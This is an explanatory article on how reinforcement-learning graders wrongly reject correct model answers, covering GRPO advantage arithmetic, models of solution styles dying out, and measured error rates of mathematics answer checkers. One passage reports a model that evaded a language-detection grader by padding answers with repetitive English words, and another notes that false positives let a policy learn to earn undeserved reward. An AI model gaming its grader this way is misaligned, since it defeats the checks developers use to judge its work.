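# When graders punish correct but unconventional reasoning during reinforcement learning

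## What is a false negative, and who does the grading?

Reinforcement learning is the part of a language model's training that works by trial and error. The model writes answers to a problem, a program scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers rely on it heavily to build models that reason well in mathematics and programming. The scoring program is called the grader (most researchers write "verifier"), and it is cheap because nobody has to be paid to read the answers. But a grader that compares strings of characters may give zero to "0.5" because the answer on file is "1/2". This mistake is a false negative, a correct response that the grader rejects, and it can lead the training algorithm to make the model less likely to give a right answer.

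### The training loop

Each round of training starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem. The model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a probability distribution over possible responses. It writes several responses to the prompt, called rollouts, which differ because each word is chosen partly by chance. The grader gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then makes rollouts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The size of the change depends on the rollout's distance from the average, called the "advantage". The updated policy then responds to the next prompt.

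The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach popular. To train a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its researchers drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). That makes 512 graded responses a step, and more than five million over the run's 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For mathematics, the grader checked the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed place such as a box. For programming contests, it ran the program against prepared test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to responses that put their reasoning between the right tags. The developers deliberately left the content of the reasoning out of the reward because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

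### What graders compare

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts graders by what they compare a response with. Set out in slightly more detail, this scheme gives six kinds of grader.

| Grader | What it examines | What it compares that with |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | the final answer, cut out of the response | a stored reference answer, by fixed rules |
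| Test suite | what a program does when it runs | the behaviour that the tests expect |
| Formal proof checker | a proof in a formal language such as Lean | the rules of logic and a formal statement of the theorem |
| Judge with a reference | the response, as a language model reads it | a stored answer or solution, sometimes with a marking scheme |
| Judge with a rubric | the response, as a language model reads it | a list of written criteria, one by one |
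| Process reward model | each step of a solution | patterns learned from examples of good and bad steps |

The answer checker is the simplest of these. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides the checker's work into three operations, any of which can go wrong: extracting a piece of text, normalising it (by stripping spaces or unifying notation, for example) and comparing the result with the reference. An answer checker cannot reject a response for its method, because the method is not part of what it checks. Similarly, a test suite checks what a program does and usually not how it does it.

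A formal proof checker examines every step but accepts any chain of valid inferences. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and the person or program that translated the original problem into that statement may have made a mistake.

When a judge does the grading, expectations about method can affect the result. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges under two conditions. In one, the judge had only the problem and the proof. In the other, it also had a model solution and a marking scheme that allots up to seven points among the parts of the proof. These additions give the judge more to go on, but they also show it one particular route. Rubrics extend the idea of a marking scheme. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) builds the reward from several weighted criteria and treats matching a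 stored answer as the special case with just one criterion.

### Two percentages that look alike

A grader can err in two directions. A false negative rejects a correct response, and a false positive accepts an incorrect one. Their rates are conditional probabilities:

- false-negative rate = P(grader rejects | response is correct)
- false-positive rate = P(grader accepts | response is incorrect)

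The condition after the bar limits the false-negative rate to correct responses, however many wrong ones the policy also produces. "Correct" here means whatever the training designer intended to reward, which is a choice. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer that rests on flawed steps counts as a false positive.

Suppose a grader scores 1,000 responses. It accepts 600, all of them correct, and rejects 400, of which 154 are also correct. So 154 of the 400 rejections (38.5%) are mistakes. But the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the grader rejects. The policy wrote 754 correct responses, so the rate is 154/754, or about 20%.

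Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 responses that a widely used answer checker had rejected and found that about 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. The paper's abstract gives this as "over 38% of model-generated responses", which is a much larger claim. The study drew four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, so the wrongly rejected responses were less than a tenth of everything the model wrote. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the false-negative rate in the proper sense, which is the share of correct responses that a checker rejects. The checkers they tested rejected 14% of correct responses on average. Much of the gap between the two figures arises because 38.5% is a share of rejected responses and 14% is a share of correct ones.

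Another reason to distrust the share of rejections that are mistakes as a measure of a grader is that it changes with the policy's skill. Suppose a grader rejects a fifth of all correct responses and every incorrect one. If the policy gets 200 of 1,000 responses right, the grader rejects 40 correct and 800 incorrect responses, so about 5% of its rejections are mistakes. If the policy gets 900 right, the same grader rejects 180 correct and 100 incorrect responses, so about 64% of its rejections are mistakes.

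Counting false negatives requires a more reliable way to tell whether an answer is correct than the grader being tested. Xu and colleagues counted a rejection as wrong only when two other language models both judged the response correct. They then checked 200 of these cases by hand and disagreed with one. In a separate audit, Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical value, so any rejection of a rewrite is provably a mistake and no second judge is needed. This test is less realistic, however, because models do not produce such rewrites in the same proportions as the audit.

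Xin also distinguishes rejecting an answer from returning no verdict, as happens when a checker crashes or times out. One of the four checkers in the audit returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites it should have been able to handle, but all of those verdicts were correct. Anyone repairing the checker needs to know which failure occurred, but if the training program scores a missing verdict as zero, both failures affect the policy in the same way.

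### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a grading error as random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The error is systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the prompt or response, such as notation, language or the presence of a keyword.

The distinction matters because the policy changes during training. Against a random error it has no remedy: however it writes, the same share of its correct responses will fail, and the rates stay constant. A systematic error gives it something to learn. In two of their experiments Egashira and colleagues built graders that rejected correct answers if they contained a certain formatting symbol, or if they were in English. A policy can escape both by writing differently, and as it does so the false-negative rate falls, although nobody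 has touched the grader. (With false positives the same mechanism is more dangerous, since the policy can learn to produce whatever earns undeserved reward.)

The errors of real answer checkers look systematic. In Xin's audit, a full stop after the expression sometimes turned an acceptance into a rejection. A follow-up, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), examined almost 25,000 groups of eight rollouts from a small open model, each group answering one prompt. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53, whereas it would be about zero if errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt. By the usual statistical adjustment, eight rollouts with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. This is weaker evidence of systematic error than it seems, because errors would bunch on harder prompts anyway, and Xin did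 not separate that effect from the effect of a shared answer format.

### Form, method and kind of response

Correct responses can depart from what a grader expects in quite different ways, and research has measured some of them far better than others.

A rejection over form occurs when a grader rejects a correct answer because of how it is written. The standard example is the pair "1/2" and "0.5". Huang and colleagues add "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a checker can match only if it can convert units. The reasoning behind such an answer may be ordinary. These rejections are also the easiest to study, because they can be identified by checking whether two expressions have the same value.

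In a rejection of method, the grader objects to how a solution reaches its answer rather than to the answer itself. A problem discussed in *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. A child has two red cubes, three blue and four green, and builds towers eight cubes high, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible? One solution splits the problem into cases by the color of the leftover cube. There are 280 towers if it is red, 420 if it is blue and 560 if it is green, for a total of 1,260. Another solution matches each tower of eight with exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes by putting the leftover cube on top, so the answer is 9!/(2!·3!·4!), or 1,260. An answer checker accepts both solutions, but a judge whose marking scheme gives a point for each of the three cases might reject the second because it has no cases.

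Some designers of graders have anticipated this. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, instructs its grader to give a different but valid method the points for the steps that play the same logical role. Rubrics carry a similar risk. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that can be answered just by noticing that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. That answer is sound, but it would fail a criterion that someone might reasonably have written with a longer solution in mind.

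Models fairly often use unfamiliar methods. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) grouped human solutions to competition problems by technique and found that, on average, 24% of the models' correct solutions matched none of the groups. Yang and colleagues found 50 valid strategies, across 80 problems and four models, that were missing from their human reference set. Neither collection of human solutions was complete, so a method missing from them is not necessarily new to mathematics. These figures show how often a grader with a narrow reference would face an unfamiliar method, but not how often it would reject one, which is measured much less often.

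Finally, the grader may be set up for the wrong kind of response. Suppose a question asks in what year two countries signed a treaty that never existed. The correct response says so and gives no year, but a checker that looks for a year will reject it. A justified refusal of a harmful request can also fail if the rubric awards points only for help. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) counts it as a fault when a rubric penalizes reasonable caveats, uncertainty or safety practices, or insists on one tool or method when several would work. However, if the prompt itself sets a strict requirement, such as exact field names in a data file, the grader can reasonably enforce it. A response that ignores the requirement has failed part of the task, so rejecting it is not a false negative.

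### When the grader is right to reject

A grader that accepted every unusual response would have no false negatives among them, but it would be useless because most unusual answers are wrong. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open models answer 150 competition questions 16 times each. The most common answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared somewhere among the 16 in 87.7%, so a minority answer was correct in only about 9%. When the majority was wrong, a minority answer was correct 43% of the time. Minority answers are therefore worth checking when the majority is wrong, but a grader without a reference answer has no simple way to identify those cases.

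The evidence about unusual routes to the usual answer is less direct than the evidence about unusual answers. Petrov and colleagues observed that models often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they cannot solve a problem. When the researchers stopped requiring proofs to be correct, a model that had solved only 34% of the problems ranked first for variety of methods. Asking models for several methods at once also lowered their accuracy by a median of 11 percentage points, but the drop depends heavily on the model. When Yang and colleagues asked for multiple strategies, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 76 problems solved out of 80 to 69, while the other three models stayed within two problems of their earlier scores and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 both times.

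## How does a wrong rejection change what the model learns?

A wrong rejection gives a correct response a reward of 0 instead of 1. Because the training algorithm compares each reward with the average for its group, the effect of the mistake depends on how the other responses in the group scored.

### One mistake in a group of eight

A common way to make this comparison is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A rollout with reward r has the advantage

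A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantage depends only on the share s of the group that the grader accepts. Every accepted rollout has an advantage of √((1−s)/s), and every rejected one has −√(s/(1−s)).

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem, and the grader rejects a correct one because it is unusual. The table shows the advantage of that response in three situations.

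| Correct responses among the eight | With correct grading | After the wrong rejection | After the wrong rejection, without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | +1.00 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| Only the unusual one | +2.65 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight | 0 | −2.65 | −0.88 |

If the grader accepts all four correct responses, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and each correct response gets an advantage of +1. If it wrongly rejects the unusual one, the mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.48. The unusual response then gets −0.77, the same as the four wrong responses. The three accepted responses rise from +1 to +1.29, and the penalty on the wrong ones shrinks from −1 to −0.77.

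When the unusual response is the only correct one, rejecting it leaves every response in the group with a reward of zero. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. With correct grading, the response would have had an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. This loss is common in practice. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 hard mathematics problems, with eight rollouts for each. Early in training, the answer checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the prompts. When language models regraded the same rollouts, that figure fell to 35%. So for roughly 15% of prompts, the policy had already produced a correct answer but could not learn from it.

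When all eight responses to a problem are correct, every advantage should be zero and the model should learn nothing from them. If the grader wrongly rejects one unusual response, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. The −2.65 is the largest penalty possible in a group of eight, and it falls on a correct answer to a problem the model has mastered. The penalty grows with group size, because a single rejected response among G has an advantage of −√(G−1). That is −3.9 for the groups of 16 used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero and −7.9 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

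*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) deliberately produces the same arithmetic by adding artificial zero-reward samples to all-correct groups so that they give some signal. Its formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses, so the penalty for a group of eight is −2.47 instead of −2.65, a minor difference.

The division by the standard deviation matters more. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), it gives a prompt with success rate p a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)). This weight is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which makes the penalty on the mastered problem 2.3 times the penalty on the half-solved one, compared with 3.4 times under GRPO. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language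 Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division improved both quality and variety when rewards came from a noisy learned model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

Gupta and Joshi describe another variant, DAPO, which discards every group in which all rewards are equal, since such groups carry no signal. This does not protect the unusual response. Without the grader's mistake, DAPO would have discarded the all-correct group, but the wrong rejection makes the rewards unequal, so the group stays in the update and the unusual response is penalized.

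Even a fairly accurate grader will often cause this. If the policy is always right and the grader rejects 5% of its responses independently, about a third of all groups of eight contain at least one wrong rejection. If the same number of errors is concentrated on certain prompts, fewer groups are affected. If the grader rejects all eight responses, perhaps because the reference is in a notation that none of them uses, the group gives no signal, because a rejection pushes the policy away from one way of answering only when the grader accepts another response to the same prompt.

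### Repeated mistakes against one style

A single bad update changes the model only slightly. The effect is more serious if the grader keeps rejecting the same solution style, because the small changes add up. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how large the total change could become.

Suppose a policy has two response styles, usual and unusual, and both always give the right answer. The grader accepts every usual response and rejects an unusual one with probability f. The average reward is 1 for the usual style and 1 − f for the unusual one. If a fraction x of responses are unusual, the average reward over all responses is 1 − fx.

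To follow x over time, the model borrows the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff lies above or below the average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO in these terms, with recurring lines of reasoning as the competing types. For the two styles it gives

dx/dt = x · [(1 − f) − (1 − fx)] = −f · x(1 − x)

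The odds of the usual style over the unusual one, (1 − x)/x, grow exponentially at rate f. Any f above zero therefore drives the unusual style's share of responses toward zero, and a smaller f only slows the decline. With f = 0.5, the share falls from 20% to 1% in 6.4 units of time (a unit being a fixed number of training steps at a given learning rate). With f = 0.05, the same fall takes 64 units.

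Only the difference between the styles' rejection rates matters here. If the grader rejected 10% of the responses in each style, their average rewards would be equal and the odds would not move. But a grader that rejects half of the unusual responses and no others also has an overall false-negative rate of 10% when the unusual style has a 20% share. The overall rate therefore cannot tell a developer whether a style is in danger. (It does affect the speed of learning, a separate question taken up later.)

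### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training recipes include something that works against extinction, namely a penalty on how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability of response y under the policy, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and the sum runs over all responses. The divergence is zero if the two models agree and large if the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely write. Training then maximises the average reward minus b times the divergence, so b sets the strength of the penalty.

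*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective. At the optimum, shifting probability between responses cannot improve the objective, so R(y) − b · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every response, where R(y) is its reward. Solving for π(y) gives π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/b), times a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) divides this expression for one response by the same expression for another. The constant cancels, and the odds between the two responses equal their starting odds times exp(reward difference/b).

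In the two-style model, the difference in average reward is f, so training multiplies the odds by exp(f/b). The unusual style no longer disappears completely, but it may come close. If f = 0.5, b = 0.1 and the unusual style starts with a 20% share, the odds begin at 4 to 1 in favour of the usual style. Training multiplies them by exp(5), or about 148, so they end at about 594 to 1 and the unusual style's share falls to 0.17%. The overall false-negative rate falls from 10% to below 0.1%, because the policy has almost stopped writing what the grader rejects. Anyone who tested the grader on the finished model's responses would think it was nearly perfect.

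Much smaller rejection rates also matter. With b = 0.1, rejecting 7% of unusual responses doubles the odds against them. Developers often choose a weaker penalty than this. *DeepSeekMath* set b to 0.04, at which f = 0.5 would leave the unusual style in about one response in a million. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value, at which a reward difference of just 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. Some recipes have no penalty at all. *AgentMath* (2025) follows DAPO in omitting it to encourage exploration, but in the two-style model only the penalty keeps the unusual style from disappearing.

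The penalty also determines whether fixing the grader can bring the unusual style back. Once the grader stops making mistakes, f is zero and both styles earn the same reward. With the penalty, the best policy again has the starting model's odds, so training would slowly return the unusual style to 20%. Without it, equal rewards do not push the odds in either direction, so the style stays as rare as it was when the grader was fixed.

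These figures depend on details that vary between real training programs. GRPO divides reward differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most about 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1. This at least roughly doubles the differences and strengthens the pressure. However, GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's penalty may in effect estimate the divergence with the roles of the two models swapped. Under their formula for that penalty, the unusual style in the example would fall only to about 3.4%, rather than 0.17%.

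*Echo Chamber* (2025) provides some experimental support for the general picture. It pretrained models on mixtures of mathematics datasets, each with its own answer format, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models settled on one format within the first pass over the problems, and a stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in the other formats. The experiment was not designed to study wrong rejections, so it supports what the model implies about the penalty but not its prediction about f.

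### Where the simple model goes wrong

The replicator equation idealises the update. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses plain gradient ascent with a separate adjustable score for each outcome. It shows that the log-odds between two outcomes change at a rate equal to the difference between their values of probability times advantage. For the two styles, this rate is 2f · x(1 − x), whereas the replicator equation gives f. The rate shrinks as the unusual style becomes rare, so that style's share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, far more slowly than exponential decay.

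By the same analysis, a common correct style can gain on a rare one even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose that 40% of responses are correct and usual, 10% are correct and unusual, and 50% are wrong. Every correct response then has a reward 0.5 above the average. Probability times advantage is 0.20 for the usual style and 0.05 for the unusual one, so the usual style gains on it. Rad and colleagues reach a similar result for GRPO with grading errors spread evenly over styles, where the correct style that starts out most common ends up taking over. Such errors create no preference between styles, but a rare style may still dwindle while the policy makes mistakes. The disappearance of a style during training is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a biased grader.

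GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Once a token (a word or piece of a word) has become more likely by a set fraction, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 60% can rise to 72%. *AgentMath* raises the upper limit to help rare tokens. This could help an unusual solution spread when the grader accepts it, but doesn't protect a solution the grader rejects. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping hardly changes the overall course of training if each update is small compared with the limits.

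Chance matters too, because training uses only the responses the policy samples. A style that makes up 20% of responses is missing from about 17% of groups of eight, and one that makes up 1% is missing from about 92%. Rad and colleagues compare the resulting fluctuations to genetic drift, the random rise and fall of gene variants in a small population. A rare style can disappear by chance even if the grader makes no mistakes, or last longer than the equations predict when the grader is biased against it.

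### Changing form and changing method

The two-style model also treats each style as a single block that training can only make more or less common. But a language model generates text token by token, and two solutions to the same problem share many tokens. *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a wrong rejection penalises the sound algebra along with whatever caused the rejection. Training on the accepted responses, which contain much of the same algebra, raises its probability. Since the advantages in a group add up to zero, these opposing effects should largely cancel where the responses agree. The remaining penalty falls mostly on the tokens that distinguish the rejected response from the others.

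If the grader rejects a solution for its notation, the tokens that cause the rejection may be a few characters near the end, and the policy can change them while keeping its method. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the grader rejects half of the unusual solutions only because they end in a certain notation. If training only removes those responses, the other half still earn full reward, and the method's share falls from 20% to about 11%, rather than to 0.17%. If the policy instead learns to write all its unusual solutions in the accepted notation, the method's share may not fall at all.

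Egashira and colleagues showed how easily a policy makes such changes by having the grader reject answers that used a formatting symbol or English. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of several decimal numbers. The symbol was "\[", which opens a displayed formula. It was the most common formatting pattern under a faultless grader, so the rule against it penalized the models' normal way of writing. Final accuracy barely changed under this rule, at 85.2% for Qwen and 93.0% for OLMo, compared with 85.6% and 93.5% under a faultless grader.

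When the grader rejected correct answers in English, it rejected almost every answer at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy improved after a delay. OLMo found an easier way to avoid rejection, adding repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. Changing the form of an answer sometimes reduced accuracy, however. When the researchers reversed the formatting rule, so that the grader rejected correct answers without the symbol, Qwen again lost almost no accuracy, but OLMo ended at 84.6%, nearly nine points below its result with a faultless grader.

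Research on models' internal features suggests why training usually changes the form of their output so easily. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared a model's features before and after brief training. The features that grew stronger mostly represented operators, formula delimiters and breaks between steps, rather than the content of the problems. Artificially strengthening these features in the original model gave it about the same accuracy as the trained one. Much of the early improvement came from presenting answers the model could already compute in a form the grader could extract.

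A method is harder to swap because the choice usually comes early in a solution and most of what follows depends on it. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the gains from training mainly to this early part of the reasoning, where the model represents the problem and chooses a strategy. The policy must also already be able to use the alternative method. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a line of reasoning that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because the algorithm can only reinforce what the policy samples. If the grader rejects the only method the policy can use for a problem, every reward in the group is zero and the policy has no other method to switch to.

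Even if the policy knows another method, that method may suit the problem less well. *Select and Improve* (2026) took models that had more than one reasoning pattern and trained them on different mixtures of two kinds of problem. After training, the share of responses that used one of the patterns closely matched the share of problems that pattern suited. Reinforcement learning had matched patterns to problems, and a grader biased against a method would interfere with this matching.

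Wrong rejections can lower accuracy by making training favour a less reliable method. Suppose an unusual method always gives the policy the right answer to a certain kind of problem, but the grader rejects half of those solutions. A standard method gives the policy the right answer only 60% of the time, but the grader accepts it whenever it is right. The unusual method earns an average reward of 0.5 and the standard one 0.6, so training favours the standard method, and real accuracy falls from 100% towards 60% unless the policy gets better at that method along the way. If the grader rejected fewer than 40% of the unusual solutions, training would favour the unusual method because it would still earn more. The experiments by Egashira and colleagues cannot show how often graders in real training reject enough correct solutions to favour the worse method. Their graders rejected correct answers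 at random or because of formatting or language, but never because of the method, and adding up decimals leaves little choice of method.

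## How often do mathematics answer checkers reject correct answers?

Widely used answer checkers reject between 5% and 22% of correct responses on four common mathematics training sets, depending on the checker and the dataset. They reject about half of correct responses to general science questions.

### Extracting, normalising and comparing

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures in all three of a checker's operations. The examples come from the company's public ranking of open models, which had used a poor checker.

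The simplest failures were in extraction. The old checker searched for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." If a response ended with "So it's" and a fraction, or put its answer in a box, the checker found nothing to compare and marked it wrong. It is debatable whether all of these were false negatives, since the prompt contained five worked examples of the expected ending. But the ranking was supposed to measure mathematical ability, which has little to do with how a response words its closing sentence.

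Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language that often has several commands for the same thing (`\frac` and `\dfrac` both print a fraction), which makes answers harder to normalise. Simple checkers strip spaces and convert equivalent commands to one form. More elaborate ones use software such as SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, to translate the text into a mathematical object. The old checker could not translate "100%", intervals or matrices, and it turned the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 into the number 0.

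The comparison itself can work in three ways:

- **As text.** The checker matches characters, so it rejects "0.5" if the reference is "1/2".
- **As numbers.** The checker evaluates both answers and accepts a small difference. This handles 1/2 and 0.5, but someone has to choose the tolerance. One checker that Xin audited allows a relative difference of one in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards.
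- **As symbols.** The checker tries to show that two formulas are equal, for instance by simplifying their difference to zero. This covers answers that contain letters, but the simplification can fail or run out of time.

Many checkers combine these methods, and the combination may depend on which software is installed. The documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, describes a checker that compares answers symbolically if a package called Math-Verify is installed and otherwise compares them as text.

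Hugging Face wrote Math-Verify to replace its old answer checker. When the company regraded all 3,751 models in its ranking, the average score rose by 4.66 percentage points, or 61 more of the 1,324 problems marked correct. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because those models usually put their answers in a box, and the old checker marked boxed answers wrong. These were test scores, but a training program that used the old checker would have given the same answers a reward of zero.

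### Precision and recall

Huang and colleagues measured the rate most directly. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, had several models answer them, and asked GPT-4o whether each answer matched the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

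The results come as precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, so the false-negative rate is one minus recall. The three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics, which means that they almost never accepted a wrong answer. Their recall on responses from one strong open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was lower:

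| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The paper highlights a false-negative rate of 14%, which is the average for VERL, the weakest of the three checkers in mathematics. The other two reject 7% to 8% of correct responses. VERL mainly matches text, while the others interpret LaTeX, which probably explains most of the gap. Even the best checker rejected 42% of correct responses to the science questions, which come from a dataset that spans subjects such as physics and finance and has much less uniform answers.

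Recall also fell as the models got better. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on the two models that write long chains of reasoning and was higher on the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models can solve, whose answers are harder to compare. A checker's false-negative rate therefore depends on the model and the questions, and a rate measured with a weak model on easy problems will probably underestimate the rate for a strong model.

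The figures leave out correct responses that were rejected because the reference answer was wrong. GPT-4o judged whether a response agreed with the reference, so these responses counted as incorrect and their rejections as justified. Gupta and Joshi treat wrong or incomplete references as a separate source of grading errors.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supports the idea that the form of the answer matters a great deal. It trained models with rule-based checkers and with judges, and found that a strong judge is very important when answers are harder to verify. The choice between them mattered less on DeepScaleR, probably because many of its answers are plain numbers from competitions.

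### What the rejected answers look like

Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 responses that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected and found that about 87,000 had correct answers. The responses came from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model given a large collection of problems, Big-Math-RL-Verified. Two models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok 3 Mini, reviewed the rejections. The researchers kept only responses with a boxed answer, so a missing box did not cause any of the mistaken rejections.

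The paper does not give a false-negative rate for this audit, but its counts imply a rate of at least about 10%, which is consistent with the mathematics figures from Huang and colleagues. The model wrote just over a million responses, of which Prime Verifier accepted at most about 780,000. Even if all of those were correct, the 87,000 wrong rejections would be about 10% of all correct responses.

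The count of 87,000 may be too low. The manual check of 200 responses found one mistake, but it covered only responses that both models had approved and did not look for correct responses that one of them had turned down. On the other hand, some of the printed examples of false negatives rely on lenient grading. In one, 1.3% counts as correct where the reference is 1.27%, and in another, 18.8 counts as correct where the reference is 18.8°.

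Xu and colleagues sorted the causes of these rejections into seven classes with 31 subtypes, and used Grok 3 Mini to assign the labels. The most common cause was language, meaning that the reference or the response contained ordinary words. For example, one question asks whether a stopped clock or a slow one is right more often. The model answered "stopped", but the checker could not match this to the reference, which is a full sentence. The second most common cause was formatting, such as missing spaces. The third was notation, such as writing the same set of numbers as the interval (−∞, −5) or the inequality k < −5.

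Checkers sometimes reject an answer that is more exact than the reference answer. In a problem about two people sharing a job, the reference answer was 6.46, and the checker rejected the model's answer of 84/13 days, which is the exact value.

### Wrong rejections during training

Xu and colleagues regraded the rollouts from their training runs on 5,000 hard problems to measure how often correct responses were rejected during training, which an audit of stored responses cannot show. On average, about 20% of rollouts were correct responses that Prime Verifier had rejected. The false-negative rate, which counts only correct responses, must have been higher because many of the other rollouts were wrong. By the end of training, Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct response on 46.7% of the problems for one model and 50.5% for the other.

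The wrong rejections were concentrated on certain problems. Each problem got 96 rollouts during training, eight in each of 12 passes. About half the problems never had a rollout wrongly rejected, whereas practically all would have if every rollout had an independent 20% chance of it. On the affected problems, the checker therefore wrongly rejected around 40% of all rollouts. This helps to explain why, early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every correct rollout for roughly 15% of prompts.

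The share of problems on which the checker had rejected a correct answer at least once rose steadily during training. This share is cumulative and could not have fallen, so its rise is weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the model was exploring answer formats the checker did not recognise, though they may still be right.

The 20% figure is also probably higher than it would be in a typical training run, because the researchers picked problems on which smaller models had low pass rates. Wrongly rejecting correct answers lowers a problem's pass rate, so this selection tends to favor problems that checkers grade badly.

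### Testing checkers with rewritten answers

Both studies rely on language models to judge which answers are correct. Xin's audit does not, because it tests checkers on reference answers rewritten in ways that cannot change their value, such as `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a full stop.

The study applied 43 rewriting rules to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Some of these verdicts don't test for false negatives, because the rule deliberately changes the value or adds something, such as a box or a unit, that the checker may not claim to handle. The main results therefore use about 114,000 verdicts on rewrites that preserve the value and fall within what each checker is meant to cover.

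| Checker | Accepted, within its intended scope | Accepted, all equivalent rewrites | Largest source of failures within scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | 87% | spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Text, then numbers, then symbols | 87.3% | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
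| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% | spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

The inputs differed slightly between checkers because each checker has a different scope, although Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a result on identical inputs. The text normaliser, for example, is not meant to handle unreduced fractions or sets, and rejects all of them. The third column adds such out-of-scope cases back, using rejection rates that the paper lists separately. This removes the normaliser's lead and widens the gap between the two configurations of Math-Verify.

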